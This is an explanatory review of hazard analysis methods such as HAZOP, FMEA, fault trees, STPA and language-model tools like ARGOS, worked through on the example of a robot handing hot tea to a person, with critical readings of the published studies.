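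| Offer, recipient, other than | Robot holds the tea out to a child | Child has climbed into the armchair | Child grabs the mug and spills it | None | Check who is in the chair |
| Release, recipient, before | Robot lets go before the person has a firm hold | Person lifts the mug slightly, then draws back | Mug falls into the person's lap | Weight check | Also check for fingers around the handle |
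| Release, amount, less | Mug is lighter than the robot expects | Person asked for half a cup | Robot lets go with nobody holding the mug | None | Look for a change in weight |

A brainstorm would probably miss the last hazard, because people tend to associate spills with full mugs and less tea seems safer. If the mug weighs 350 grams and holds 250 grams of tea, the robot measures 600 grams and waits for the person to take some of the weight before letting go. With half as much tea, it measures 475 grams, which is already below its limit, so it opens its fingers before the person has taken any of the weight. The team finds this hazard only because the worksheet includes the amount of tea at a step where it seems irrelevant.

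At five minutes a cell, the 220-cell worksheet would take more than 18 hours, and many cells would be meaningless, like "reverse temperature". Crawley criticises teams that worked through every guide word even when the result made no sense, and recommends listing the realistic combinations of guide word and parameter in a matrix beforehand. If the matrix kept 90 cells, the discussion would take seven and a half hours.

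A cell that looks meaningless may still describe a real hazard. "Release, amount, less" looks like a good cell to delete, and so does "offer, recipient, reverse" until someone reads it as the person handing the mug back, perhaps still half full and hot. A team could spend thirty seconds on each of the 220 cells before deleting any. This would take under two hours, which seems worthwhile for a robot that will enter thousands of homes.

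HAZOP also looks at one deviation at a time, as Elhosary points out, and Primatech, a process-safety company, lists multiple and compound deviations among HAZOP's weaknesses. Tea that is slightly too hot may be tolerable, and so may a person who is slightly slow to take hold, but together they could cause a bad scald. Checking all 24,090 pairs of the 220 cells would take about 2,000 hours at five minutes each.

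A team can instead read down the table's safeguards column and look for safeguards that another deviation would defeat. For example, the weight check protects against letting go too soon, but a half-full mug defeats it. The team could therefore test the two deviations together, using a half-full mug and a person who reaches for it and then draws back. STPA, a method that looks for commands that become unsafe in some context, is another way to find such combinations.

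A more basic problem is that none of the 220 cells covers what is in the kettle. If someone has left descaling solution in it, the robot could meet the intent for all five parameters and still serve an acid. Adding a sixth parameter, "contents", would create 44 more cells, including "fill, contents, other than", which would catch the mistake. But the team has to think of that parameter first, and the guide words don't help them do so.

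### HAZOP-UML: taking the parameters from diagrams

Robotics researchers have tried to choose parameters more systematically. In *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML*, Guiochet (2016) takes the parameters from diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation for describing software and other systems. Engineers already draw these diagrams while designing the robot, so the analyst can start from them and update the worksheet when the design changes.

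A *use case* describes something that a person wants to do with the robot. The analyst takes from it the conditions that must hold before the task starts, throughout it, or when it ends. One of Guiochet's examples is MIRAS, a robotic walker that helps elderly people stand up, walk and sit down. Its use case for standing up has nine conditions, such as the robot being in front of the patient and the patient holding both handles. Applying six guide words to each of them gives 54 possible deviations.

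One condition is that the battery has enough charge for the patient to stand up and sit down again. With the guide word "no", the analyst considers a robot that starts with too little charge and stops while the patient is rising, which could cause a fall. The analyst recommends working out the worst-case power use in advance and relying on the lowest estimate of the remaining charge. With "other than", the battery has enough charge, but the robot wrongly judges it to be low and refuses to start. The patient is confused but unhurt, so the analyst makes no recommendation.

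A *sequence diagram* shows the messages that pass between the person and the robot, in order. A message can be physical, such as the patient pushing on the handles. The analyst applies guide words to each message's position in the sequence, its timing, its sender and receiver, its content, such as the force of the push, and any condition on sending it. In the tea task, the person's grip on the mug would be a message to the robot. Under "no", the person never takes hold. Under "less", the grip is too weak. Under "reverse", the robot lets go first and feels the grip afterwards.

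Guiochet reports results from three projects. The table adds together the deviations from use cases and sequence diagrams. A deviation is "interpreted" if an analyst found a meaningful reading of it.

| Project and robot | Deviations considered | Deviations interpreted | Deviations with a recommendation | Hazards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PHRIENDS, a mobile arm that can hand objects to factory workers | 1,694 | 768 | 394 | 21 |
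| MIRAS, the robotic walker | 993 | 297 | 157 | 16 |
| SAPHARI, a mobile arm that moves boxes among factory workers | 2,520 | 152 | 86 | 28 |

Each study took less than half a month of one person's work, so the number of cells was manageable. If half a month is about 80 working hours, the SAPHARI analyst averaged less than two minutes per deviation and must have dismissed most of them at a glance.

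The share of deviations that the analysts interpreted fell from 45% in PHRIENDS to 30% in MIRAS and 6% in SAPHARI, yet SAPHARI produced the longest list of hazards. The robots differed, and the analysts (an engineer, a postdoctoral researcher and a PhD student) may have had different ideas of what was worth writing down. A large number of deviations is poor evidence of a thorough study, because many deviations lead to the same hazard. In MIRAS, a fall caused by the robot came up 51 times in the use cases and 37 times in the sequence diagrams.

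Some guide words were much more productive than others. In PHRIENDS, all 95 deviations that "other than" produced from use-case conditions had a meaningful interpretation, compared with 3 of 39 for "late". Guiochet kept the unproductive guide words because they might matter for another robot.

For MIRAS, Guiochet also compared the results with a preliminary hazard analysis, a workshop in which a safety analyst and robotics experts looked for hazards early in the design. The workshop found six hazards. HAZOP-UML found those six and ten more, including the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, which appeared in just one row of the worksheet. This is encouraging, but HAZOP-UML involved up to two weeks of desk work, so the guide words may not account for all of the additional hazards. The sixteen hazards vary in importance, from a patient falling without an alarm to frequent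 false alarms.

The MIRAS analyst also used a third kind of diagram, a *state machine*, which shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them. Considering another 215 deviations from this diagram led to new recommendations but revealed no new hazards.

In a classic HAZOP study, a team discusses each deviation. In HAZOP-UML, one analyst can do most of the analysis, because the diagrams already contain knowledge from engineers and, for MIRAS, from doctors. The analyst lists any assumptions, and the experts check them and the results at the end. This saves the experts' time but makes the study depend heavily on the diagrams, which are incomplete. Guiochet notes that they don't include environmental conditions such as light level. The method also leaves out machine hazards such as electrocution, on the grounds that existing standards cover them.

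### Hazards outside the robot's task

Researchers at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory ran into the same problem with a robot much like the one in the tea task. *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (Dogramadzi, Giannaccini et al., 2014) describes a planned robot waiter that would take an order, fetch a drink and deliver it. In six sessions in 2011, the team went through the robot's tasks with guide words from SHARD, a variant of HAZOP for software. They found many internal errors, such as the arm hitting the table or the gripper holding a cup too loosely.

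As the sessions went on, the team talked less about failures inside the robot and more about what the robot might encounter. If it crosses the room too fast, hitting a chair does slight damage, but hitting a child may cause serious injury. The guide words applied to the robot's design, so they didn't prompt anyone to ask who or what else was in the room. Dogramadzi and colleagues warn that a set of guide words can look complete and mislead a manufacturer into thinking the hazard assessment is complete too.

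The description of the waiter also assumed that cups would have lids and that the robot would need no special behaviour for hot drinks. These assumptions would remove most of the temperature hazards from the tea worksheet before anyone applied a guide word.

Dogramadzi and colleagues came to distinguish *mission tasks*, which the robot needs to do its job, from *non-mission tasks*, which it needs to cope with everything else without causing an accident. Fetching a drink is a mission task, and avoiding a dog on the way is a non-mission task. They suspect that non-mission tasks make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do, and they criticise an earlier analysis of the MIRAS walker for leaving out non-mission tasks. Guiochet's later list includes collisions with bystanders but has no entries for pets, wet floors or clutter.

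Their alternative, *environmental survey hazard analysis*, starts from the surroundings. The analysts go through three groups of things that the robot might meet:

- **Features of the environment** include rooms, floor surfaces, fixed features such as doors and mirrors, and conditions such as light and temperature.
- **Obstacles and simple objects** are sorted by shape, as points, lines, surfaces or solid objects.
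- **Agents** move with a purpose, and include people, animals, other robots and automatic machines.

For each item, the analysts describe how the robot should interact with it, how the interaction could fail, what harm could follow and what would prevent it. For example, a wheeled guide robot in a care home should avoid the stairs. If it fails to detect them, it could fall on somebody. Possible measures include a sensor that points at the floor, a baby gate, and a warning to users that the robot can't climb stairs.

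This survey would give the tea team prompts for the wet floor and the oxygen tube across the armrest, neither of which has a prompt in the 220 cells. The tube is a line-shaped obstacle, and the list for the care home already includes water on the floor. The list also has entries few people would think of in a meeting about tea, such as full-height mirrors, spilt beads, robot pets and children who play with the robot.

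Dogramadzi and colleagues argue that the main categories are complete because, for instance, every object has a shape. But a category for line-shaped obstacles helps only if someone thinks of the oxygen tube. A student compiled the care-home list by brainstorming, and the researchers say a commercial product would need a survey of a real site. They also had trouble analysing a search-and-rescue robot because nobody on the team knew enough about rescue work. The method helps a team brainstorm about things that a task description leaves out, but it still depends on what the team knows.

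The evidence for it comes from small trials. In one, four people analysed the robot waiter for less than two hours. They found many safety requirements, but needed help from the researchers and left one column of the worksheet unused. Dogramadzi and colleagues expect that listing every interaction by hand will become too much work as robots take on more tasks in more places. They also expect that a dependable robot will have to identify new features of its surroundings while it works.

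### EHAZOP: ethical hazards

A robot can also harm someone without spilling or hitting anything. If it brings tea at four every afternoon without being asked, its user may gradually stop getting up to make her own. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) adapts HAZOP to look for ethical hazards like this loss of independence. Its seven guide words are "more", "less", "early", "late", "opposite", "in addition" and "never". Ordinary HAZOP looks at departures from what the designer intends, but these guide words describe departures from what the user expects, so a robot can work exactly as designed and still produce a deviation.

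The researchers tried the method on Ari, a humanoid social robot. They gave it three imagined functions: reminding someone to take medicine, offering a video call when the person seems lonely, and suggesting exercises after a long period without movement. They had time to discuss only two of the functions and the robot's physical design. They applied the guide word "more" to consider what could happen if the robot monitored the user more than the user expected. One hazard was a loss of privacy. A less obvious one was that if the robot wrongly concludes that someone is lonely and keeps saying so, the person may start to doubt their own feelings.

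The workshop produced 21 entries, two of which described hazards missing from BS 8611, the British standard on robot ethics. The participants thought they would probably have missed three of the hazards without the method. However, all five participants were the paper's authors, and no comparison group brainstormed without guide words.

A second workshop involved 13 school students aged 13 to 17 and a smaller robot, Pepper. In *X-HAZOP*, Menon, Rainer and colleagues added the guide word "different" and report that 75% of those who answered the question (at most nine students) thought they would have missed at least one hazard without the method. But people are not very good at judging what they would have thought of otherwise. The students did notice faster than the researchers had that the robot's prompts to move or socialise may clash with cultures that value stillness or solitude. This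 supports inviting a wider range of people, whichever method they use.

Menon and colleagues found that the discussion went best when participants could move freely between guide words without finishing each one. This may well produce better ideas, but it loses one of HAZOP's main advantages, which is that the team knows when it has finished. A recorder could preserve both benefits by ticking off each combination as it comes up, so that the team can return to the unticked ones at the end.

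## Methods that start from failures or from control actions

A HAZOP team starts from what each part of a design should do and looks for ways it could do something else. Engineers can also start from a broken part and work out what harm it could cause, or start from an accident and work back to its causes. Both approaches are older than HAZOP and suit machines whose accidents come mostly from parts breaking. But a household robot can also scald someone while every part works as built. STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts from the commands in a system and covers these accidents as well.

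### Failure mode and effects analysis

In *failure mode and effects analysis* (FMEA), an analyst lists the parts of a system and the ways each part can fail, then works out the cause and effect of every failure. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) traces the method to a 1949 procedure for weapons systems. NASA later used it in the Apollo programme. Analysts often score each failure from 1 to 10 on how severe it is, how often it happens and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores to get a *risk priority number*, and engineers usually deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

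For the tea task, a few rows might look like this, with invented scores:

| Part | Failure | Cause | Effect | Severity × frequency × difficulty of detection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight sensor in the fingers | Reads 150 grams too low | Worn wiring | Robot lets go of a full mug with nobody holding it | 9 × 3 × 7 = 189 |
| Thermometer | Reads 15°C too low | Steam gets into the casing | Robot offers tea at 75°C | 8 × 3 × 8 = 192 |
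| Gripper motor | Stops with the fingers closed | Overheating | Person tugs at the mug and tea slops out | 5 × 2 × 2 = 20 |

These rows give an engineer specific actions to take, such as fitting a second weight sensor. The priority numbers need more careful interpretation, because a rare but deadly failure that scored 10 × 1 × 2 would get 20, the same as the stuck gripper. Thomas also criticises FMEA for considering only one failure at a time and for devoting as much effort to harmless failures as to dangerous ones.

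### Fault tree analysis

Bell Laboratories developed *fault tree analysis* in 1961 to find combinations of failures that could launch a Minuteman missile by accident. The analyst puts the accident at the top of a diagram and breaks it down into causes, joined by gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the causes below it happen, whereas one cause is enough at an OR gate.

A small tree for the tea task could look like this:

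- Tea hotter than 60°C lands in the person's lap (AND)
  - The robot offers tea hotter than 60°C (OR)
    - The thermometer reads too low
    - The thermometer loses contact with the mug
  - The mug drops (OR)
    - The weight sensor reads too low
    - The gripper loses power and its fingers open

A *minimal cut set* is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the accident. This tree has four, each pairing a thermometer fault with a fault that drops the mug. Unlike FMEA, a fault tree can therefore show which failures are dangerous only in combination.

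The analyst can also estimate how often the accident will happen. Suppose each of the two thermometer faults occurs once in 1,000 hand-overs and each of the two faults that drop the mug occurs once in 2,000. The tea is then too hot about once in 500 hand-overs, and the mug drops about once in 1,000. If the faults are independent, the accident, which requires both events, happens about once in 500,000 hand-overs. But if steam from the mug disables the thermometer and the weight sensor together once in 10,000 hand-overs, the accident is about fifty times as likely. Thomas recounts how engineers mistakenly treated two O-ring seals on the space shuttle Challenger as independent, when cold weather affected both.

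The gates in a fault tree help an analyst combine causes but don't help identify them. Thomas describes a fault tree for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that included the failure to display a warning but left out the possibility that a controller would not notice a displayed warning. Fault tree analysis also has no rule for when to stop breaking causes down, and analysts often stop where the causes become hard to understand.

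### When every part works

Suppose the person in the armchair has dozed off with an open hand in her lap. The planner treats the open hand as a sign that she is ready, and the robot lowers the mug into her palm. Her palm takes some of the weight, the sensor correctly reads 480 grams, and the fingers open because the reading is below the 500-gram limit. The mug tips over. Every part worked as designed, so an FMEA that considers only broken parts would not include this accident.

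An analyst could add a box labelled "planner makes a bad choice" to the fault tree. Thomas notes that analysts often add a similar "software failure" box and analyse it no further, which gives the software's developers little help. Thomas also sees little point in estimating the probability of a software error, since anyone who knows about the error should fix it. This argument is weaker for a learned model, because a developer may know that a VLM mistakes sleeping people for waking ones in 2% of test pictures but not know how to correct the error. However, the 2% depends on the choice of pictures, so it is much less reliable in a fault tree than a sensor's failure rate.

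Accidents like this happened long before robots used VLMs. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander. Sensors on its legs were supposed to detect the landing, but they also produced false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers expected those signals, but the software requirements did not include them, so the software treated them as a touchdown and shut off the engines 40 metres above the ground.

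### STPA's four steps

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed STPA for systems in which parts that work correctly can still cause accidents through their interactions. The method treats safety as a control problem. Someone or something must keep the system out of dangerous states, and the analyst looks for ways this control could go wrong.

In the first step, the analyst lists the *losses* to prevent, such as an injury or a ruined carpet, and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard in STPA is a state of the whole system that will cause a loss in the worst circumstances. For the tea task, one hazard is "a mug of hot tea near a person has no firm support", since an elbow could knock the mug over. A faulty weight sensor is a possible cause of this hazard, so it does not belong on the list. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most about seven to ten hazards. The analyst then rewrites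 each hazard as a safety constraint, such as "a mug of hot tea near a person must always have firm support".

The second step is to draw the *control structure*, a diagram of who or what controls what. Its basic unit is a loop. Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis*, divide the loop into a controller, an actuator that carries out its commands, the process it controls, and a sensor that reports back. When the robot hands over the tea, the loop runs as follows:

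planner → "release the cup" → gripper → mug and person's hand → camera and weight sensor → planner

The controller also has a *process model*, its internal representation of the situation, which may be wrong. In Thomas (2024), *STPA Introduction*, the lander's process model changes to "on the ground" after the false touchdown signal, and the computer disables the thrusters. The 480-gram reading from the sleeper's palm could cause a similar error in the tea robot's process model.

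In ordinary software, the process model usually consists of variables that an engineer can inspect. A VLM may have no variable for "awake". Its plan may include "the person is ready", but an engineer can't be sure that what this statement describes led to the command.

The full diagram would have other loops. The person controls the robot by speaking to it and pulling on the mug, and the manufacturer controls the planner through training and updates. An analyst who leaves these loops out will miss hazards such as an update that makes the robot let go sooner.

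In the third step, the analyst takes each command and looks for contexts in which it would lead to a hazard. There are four kinds of *unsafe control action*. For "release the cup", they could include these:

| Kind | Unsafe control action |
| --- | --- |
| Not given | The planner does not release the cup when the person has a firm hold and is pulling, so tea slops out |
| Given | The planner releases the cup into the hand of someone who is asleep |
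| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner releases the cup before the person's fingers have closed around the handle |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner stops opening the fingers halfway, so the handle catches and the mug tips when the arm moves back |

Each entry lists the controller, the command and the context. The same command can be safe or dangerous depending on the context. In Thomas's example of an automatic train door, opening the door away from a platform can let a passenger fall out, but keeping it shut in an emergency can trap everyone inside.

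To make this step more systematic, Thomas lists contexts in a table and considers each one with the command given and with it withheld. Suppose the tea team uses four conditions: the person is awake or asleep, is an adult or a small child, has a firm hold or not, and the tea is hot or cool. The table then has 32 rows, two for each of the 16 contexts. When the tea is hot, releasing the cup is safe in only one of the eight contexts, where an awake adult has a firm hold. The table includes combinations that a HAZOP team would miss if it looked at one deviation at a time, such as a small child with a firm hold on a cup of hot tea.

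In the fourth step, the analyst writes *loss scenarios*, which explain how a loss could happen. Some explain why the controller might give an unsafe command. For example, the planner might release the mug too early because the robot's own hand blocks the camera, because the mug is resting on a cushion that takes some of its weight, or because the person says "I've got it" to somebody on the phone. Others explain how a loss could happen even though the command was safe. For example, the planner might correctly command the gripper to keep hold, but the mug slips because its handle is wet. STPA also considers component failures in this step, such as broken sensors and motors.

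These scenarios are the most useful output for someone writing robot tests, but they depend heavily on the analyst's imagination. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal way to write them, partly to help beginners, who can get stuck at this step, and partly to let reviewers look for gaps.

### An experiment with 21 students

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison so far, STPA has found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at a much lower cost. They have a stake in the method and refer readers to workshop talks for the details, so independent evidence would be more convincing.

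In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees at the University of Stuttgart. They randomly divided 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group analysed a train door controller, an anti-lock braking system and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, using a different method for each, and the methods were rotated so that each was tried on all three systems. For every method, the students had two hours of training and up to two hours to agree on a list of software safety requirements.

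The researchers counted the requirements on each list, recorded the time taken, and sorted the requirements into types, such as those about missing inputs or wrong outputs. The table gives averages over the three systems. Its percentages are shares of the total found by the three methods together.

| Method | Share of requirements | Share of types | Minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 40.0% | 88 |
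| FMEA | 32.6% | 63.3% | 94 |
| STPA | 44.3% | 70.0% | 116 |

The differences in the number of requirements and the extra time STPA took were statistically significant. STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA and took 23% more time. This supports the claim that STPA finds more but, at least for beginners, contradicts the claim that it takes less time. The students rated all three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

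The result is less solid than the significance tests suggest. The groups produced only nine lists, three for each method, and the students had little experience of safety analysis. The researchers sorted the requirements into types based partly on Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have favoured STPA. Asking for software requirements probably helped STPA too, since engineers devised the other two methods for hardware.

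Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call each method's share of the requirements "recall", but the three shares add up to exactly 100%. That is possible only if no two methods found the same requirement, or if the researchers counted a requirement again each time another method found it. The figures therefore can't show whether STPA found everything the other methods did, as Leveson and Thomas claim it does. The figures also can't show what all three methods missed, or whether the extra requirements would prevent serious accidents.

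The experiment is decent evidence that beginners produce longer and more varied lists with STPA than with FMEA or fault trees. It doesn't show that STPA is better than spending an afternoon carefully making a list by hand, because no group simply brainstormed. No group used HAZOP either, and none of the three systems was a robot with a learned planner.

### A robot that holds patients

*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (Stefanakos, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to MammoBot, a two-armed prototype robot that must hold and release patients with reduced upper-body strength during breast X-rays. Staff can't hold these patients themselves because of the radiation.

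The team worked out the procedure with radiographers, roboticists and representatives of people with spinal injuries, and drew it as a diagram with eight main stages. They first analysed the diagram with SHARD, the variant of HAZOP that the Bristol researchers had used on their robot waiter. They then used STPA, treating the radiographer and the patient as separate controllers, and identified 35 unsafe control actions and seven common user errors, such as trusting the automation too much. Treating patients as controllers was useful because a patient can also cause an accident, for example by moving away before the arms have returned to a safe position.

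The last stage, releasing the patient, is similar to letting go of a cup. Using SHARD, the team found that releasing too early could remove the support while the patient still relied on it, which they rated as a high hazard. They rated a late release as an annoyance because the patient would only be uncomfortable for longer. With STPA, they also identified problems such as the patient being startled by an unannounced movement and a misunderstanding about whether the procedure had finished.

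Stefanakos and colleagues tightened all 19 of their original safety and performance requirements and added eight new ones. Of these 27 changes, 13 came from SHARD alone, seven from STPA alone and seven from both. One new requirement is that no single user action may release the patient, so the robot needs a second confirmation. A tea robot could check for fingers around the handle as well as a change in weight before letting go.

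The researchers think either method alone would probably have missed some hazards. However, they limited STPA to people's actions to avoid repeating the SHARD analysis, so the two methods were bound to find different things. The study can't show what STPA would have found about the robot's own commands. The researchers also analysed a planned procedure, since MammoBot is not yet in clinical use, and nobody has tested whether the new requirements make patients safer.

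### Looking inside the learned parts

If a robot hands tea to a sleeping person, the cause may lie in its training. Two adaptations of HAZOP and STPA extend the analysis to how developers build the AI model and how the model works internally.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) divides a system into three levels. The top level is the whole machine, the middle is the development of the AI model, including collecting and labelling data, and the bottom is the model's internal layers. The analyst applies guide words at each level, including new ones such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (tampered with by an attacker).

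The paper's example is an underwater robot that looks for a dock, but the levels also fit the tea task. At the top level, the robot offers tea to somebody who is asleep. At the middle level, the analyst might use "wrong label" to find training pictures in which someone labelled every open hand as "ready to take the cup". At the bottom level, the model might shrink the camera image too much to distinguish closed eyelids from open ones.

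Separating the levels is useful because each of these causes needs a different repair, but connecting the levels is hard. Qi and colleagues suggest looking for the same or similar guide words at different levels, but admit that this works only if the experts choose their words consistently. They also use made-up numbers to sketch a network of probabilities linking causes to threats, and describe its practical use as an open challenge.

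*DeepSTPA* extends STPA in much the same way. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. It found that 29 covered only the system in operation and none analysed the inside of the AI model. DeepSTPA's control structure also includes the layers of the model and the developers, whose decisions count as control actions.

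The researchers demonstrated the method on an emergency brake for cars that had learned when to brake through trial and error in simulation. One unsafe control action was a developer designing an incomplete reward, the score used to rate the system's performance during training. A similar mistake for a tea robot would be to reward quick delivery without penalizing spills. Another unsafe control action in the brake study was a setting in one of the model's layers that made it lose too much detail.

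Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA's results as comprehensive and those of ordinary STPA as partial, but this is their own judgement, and they don't count the additional hazards. The comparison is also rather one-sided, because a diagram with more controllers and commands will produce more unsafe control actions. Some of the resulting advice, such as adding more varied training data, is standard practice that developers would probably follow without a hazard analysis. The researchers acknowledge that DeepSTPA takes more time and is harder to use.

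For household robots, analysing the training data looks more promising than analysing the layers. If an analyst learns that the data include hardly any sleeping people, a tester can write scenarios with sleeping people. Knowing that a layer might lose detail is much less helpful, because it doesn't show which pictures the robot will misread. A manufacturer that buys its VLM from another company may not have access to the training data or the layers.

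A robot may also change its behavior after delivery. For example, it may shorten its pause before letting go of the mug if its owner always takes it quickly. Diemert and Weber treat the part of a system that makes such changes as another controller, whose decisions can also be unsafe. They divide changes into those that designers can show to be safe in all conditions, those that are safe only in some conditions, and those that the system has to assess while it is running. The shorter pause would be safe only in some conditions, because the owner may be drowsy one evening or have a visitor with arthritis.

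### What each method finds in the tea task

| Method | Starting point | Example of a hazard or cause it finds | Example of what it tends to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FMEA | A part that fails | The weight sensor reads too low | A fully working robot gives tea to a sleeping person |
| Fault tree analysis | An accident | Steam disables two sensors at once | Any accident that nobody put at the top of a tree |
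| HAZOP | What the design should do | A half-full mug is light enough for the robot to let go | A wet floor that is not part of the task description |
| STPA | A command | The planner releases the cup while the person is asleep | A context that nobody included, such as numb fingers |
| Hierarchical HAZOP and DeepSTPA | The making and internals of the AI model | The training data include few sleeping people | The particular scene that the model will misread |

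STPA suits a robot with a VLM planner best, because it covers bad decisions by a working system. FMEA is still worth doing for the gripper and sensors, where failures are easier to list and engineers can often measure how frequently they occur.

The four kinds of unsafe control action cover the ways a command can go wrong, but the analyst still has to think of the contexts, such as a grip that looks firm but isn't because diabetes has numbed the person's fingers. The environmental survey from Bristol could supply some contexts, such as pets and poor light, and the STPA table could combine them with each command. But the table grows quickly, and with ten yes-or-no conditions instead of four, it would have 2,048 rows for "release the cup" alone.

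## Language models as hazard analysts

If a household robot received 200 different instructions in a year, and each needed an 18-hour HAZOP study like the one for serving tea, the analysis would take a team 3,600 hours, or roughly two years of full-time meetings. The team also couldn't analyze an instruction until someone had thought of it. Traditional hazard analysis starts from a fixed list of what the machine does, as Chen, Li and colleagues point out in *ARGOS* (2026), but a robot that accepts any spoken request has no such list.

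The number of cases to consider in STPA also grows quickly. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 commands could produce 80 unsafe control actions and 320 loss scenarios.

A language model can fill in hazard analysis forms quickly. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Workflows for Efficient HAZOP Study Generation* (Liang and Sin, 2026) reports a workflow that writes about 200 HAZOP rows in 20 minutes. Experts still have to check the rows, which would take almost seven hours at two minutes each, so the time saved depends on how many rows are correct.

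### ARGOS: from an instruction to a safety requirement

Chen and colleagues designed their method, ARGOS, for household robots that take open-ended instructions. It starts from a *seed scenario*, a short description such as "deliver hot soup while a child is playing", and works in four steps:

1. A parser picks out the words that matter for safety, such as "child" and "delivery".
2. The program looks up each word in a *rule base*, a list of physical properties written by experts. It matches words by meaning, so "kid" could find the entry for "child". That entry describes someone 80 to 120 centimetres tall who can dart sideways within 0.3 seconds.
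3. The program combines up to three of these risk factors, and a language model describes a hazard that arises from the combination. The prompt for pairs requires that the accident become impossible if either factor is absent.
4. The program retrieves relevant parts of safety standards such as ISO 13482, which covers personal care robots. The language model then uses them, along with the robot's technical limits, to write a safety requirement that engineers can test.

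In the soup example, the child darts in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup sloshes out and scalds the child. Because the emergency stop, the usual safety measure, causes the injury, ARGOS produces a requirement to limit how hard the robot brakes when it carries something hot.

This requirement creates another problem, because a robot that brakes more gently needs more distance to stop and may run into the child instead. At one metre per second, it needs about 12 centimetres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², but 50 centimetres at 1 m/s². Engineers would also have to make the robot drive more slowly with hot drinks or detect children from further away, so someone needs to analyse the new requirement as well as the original task.

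Chen and colleagues' best illustration of the rule base involves a rose and a balloon. Without the rule base, the language model treated the rose as an ordinary obstacle and limited the robot's speed to 0.1 metres per second, but a thorn can pop a balloon at any speed. ARGOS retrieved the property "thorn" and limited the force of the robot's hand instead. That is an improvement, but a thorn concentrates even a small force on a tiny point. Keeping the rose and the balloon apart would probably be safer than either limit.

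The rule base could also help with the tea task. Its entry for drowsy people gives a grip force below 10 newtons and a delay of more than 1.5 seconds in reacting to touch. Its entry for delivery requires the robot to time its release to match the recipient's grasp. Together, the two entries point almost directly to the accident in which the robot lets go of a mug in a sleeping person's hand.

However, "bring a cup of hot tea to the person in the armchair" contains no word that should match "drowsy". The prompt also forbids the language model from adding any object, event or condition that the seed doesn't mention or the task doesn't strictly need. This rule stops the model from inventing unrelated accidents, but it means the tester has to write "the person dozing in the armchair" in the seed, and so has to think of most of the hazard beforehand.

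### How good are the ARGOS scenarios?

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 seed scenarios involving vulnerable people, difficult surroundings and risky objects, and used ARGOS to expand them into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared the results with those from two simpler ways of using the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2. With plain prompting, they asked the model for a hazard directly. With step-by-step prompting, they first asked it to list the people and objects, trace the robot's movements and predict the consequences.

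Three people with backgrounds in safety-critical systems rated 108 scenarios from the three methods without knowing which method had produced each one. They scored each scenario from 1 to 10 on physical realism, *long-tail risk* (how far the scenario reveals a rare or hidden hazard) and how well an engineer could derive a safety requirement from it. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, rated the same sample.

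| Method | Realism: people / model | Long-tail risk: people / model | Use for requirements: people / model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARGOS | 7.94 / 9.46 | 7.26 / 8.56 | 7.34 / 8.91 |
| Plain prompting | 6.97 / 8.88 | 6.43 / 6.24 | 6.49 / 7.21 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 7.34 / 8.84 | 5.29 / 6.66 | 5.46 / 7.45 |

For long-tail risk, the human raters preferred plain prompting to step-by-step prompting, while Gemini ranked step-by-step prompting higher. The raters disliked the repetition in the step-by-step answers and labelled some of them "Correct Nonsense". In one case about delivering hot water, the model listed six variations on slipping. But on the full set of scenarios, Gemini also scored plain prompting slightly higher, 6.73 against 6.57, so its opposite ranking on the sample may be little more than noise.

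ARGOS came first on every measure, but its lead over plain prompting is uncertain. Human ratings of long-tail risk varied widely, with standard deviations between 2.1 and 2.7. If the sample contained 36 scenarios from each method, ARGOS's lead of 0.83 points over plain prompting is only about one and a half standard errors, which could easily be due to chance. Its lead of almost two points over step-by-step prompting is much less likely to be due to chance.

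The marking scheme also favoured ARGOS. Gemini was instructed to give high marks for long-tail risk only to scenarios with features such as several interacting factors, and the human raters used the same three criteria. The ARGOS prompt includes an explicit request for interacting factors, whereas the other two methods had no list of factors to combine. A simple hazard that nobody had thought of, such as descaling solution in the kettle, might have scored worse than an elaborate version of a familiar spill.

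A high average mark doesn't show that ARGOS found more real hazards, because ten well-written scenarios about sloshing soup could all score 8 and still describe one hazard. Nobody counted the distinct hazards or reproduced the scenarios with a robot. The closest measure compared how varied the texts were, using a statistic that roughly counts the independent ways they differ. ARGOS scored 66.7, step-by-step prompting 67.1 and plain prompting 63.7. Chen and colleagues argue that much of the variety in the step-by-step scenarios came from drifting away from the seed. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that ARGOS covers many more kinds of accident.

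The rule base is itself a list that people wrote. Its published examples include toddlers, pets, wet floors, steam and half-open drawers, but no oxygen tube across an armrest. Combining entries can reveal dangerous interactions that the experts never considered, as the soup example shows, but it can't supply a property that nobody entered. The language model missed the thorns when it had to rely on its own knowledge.

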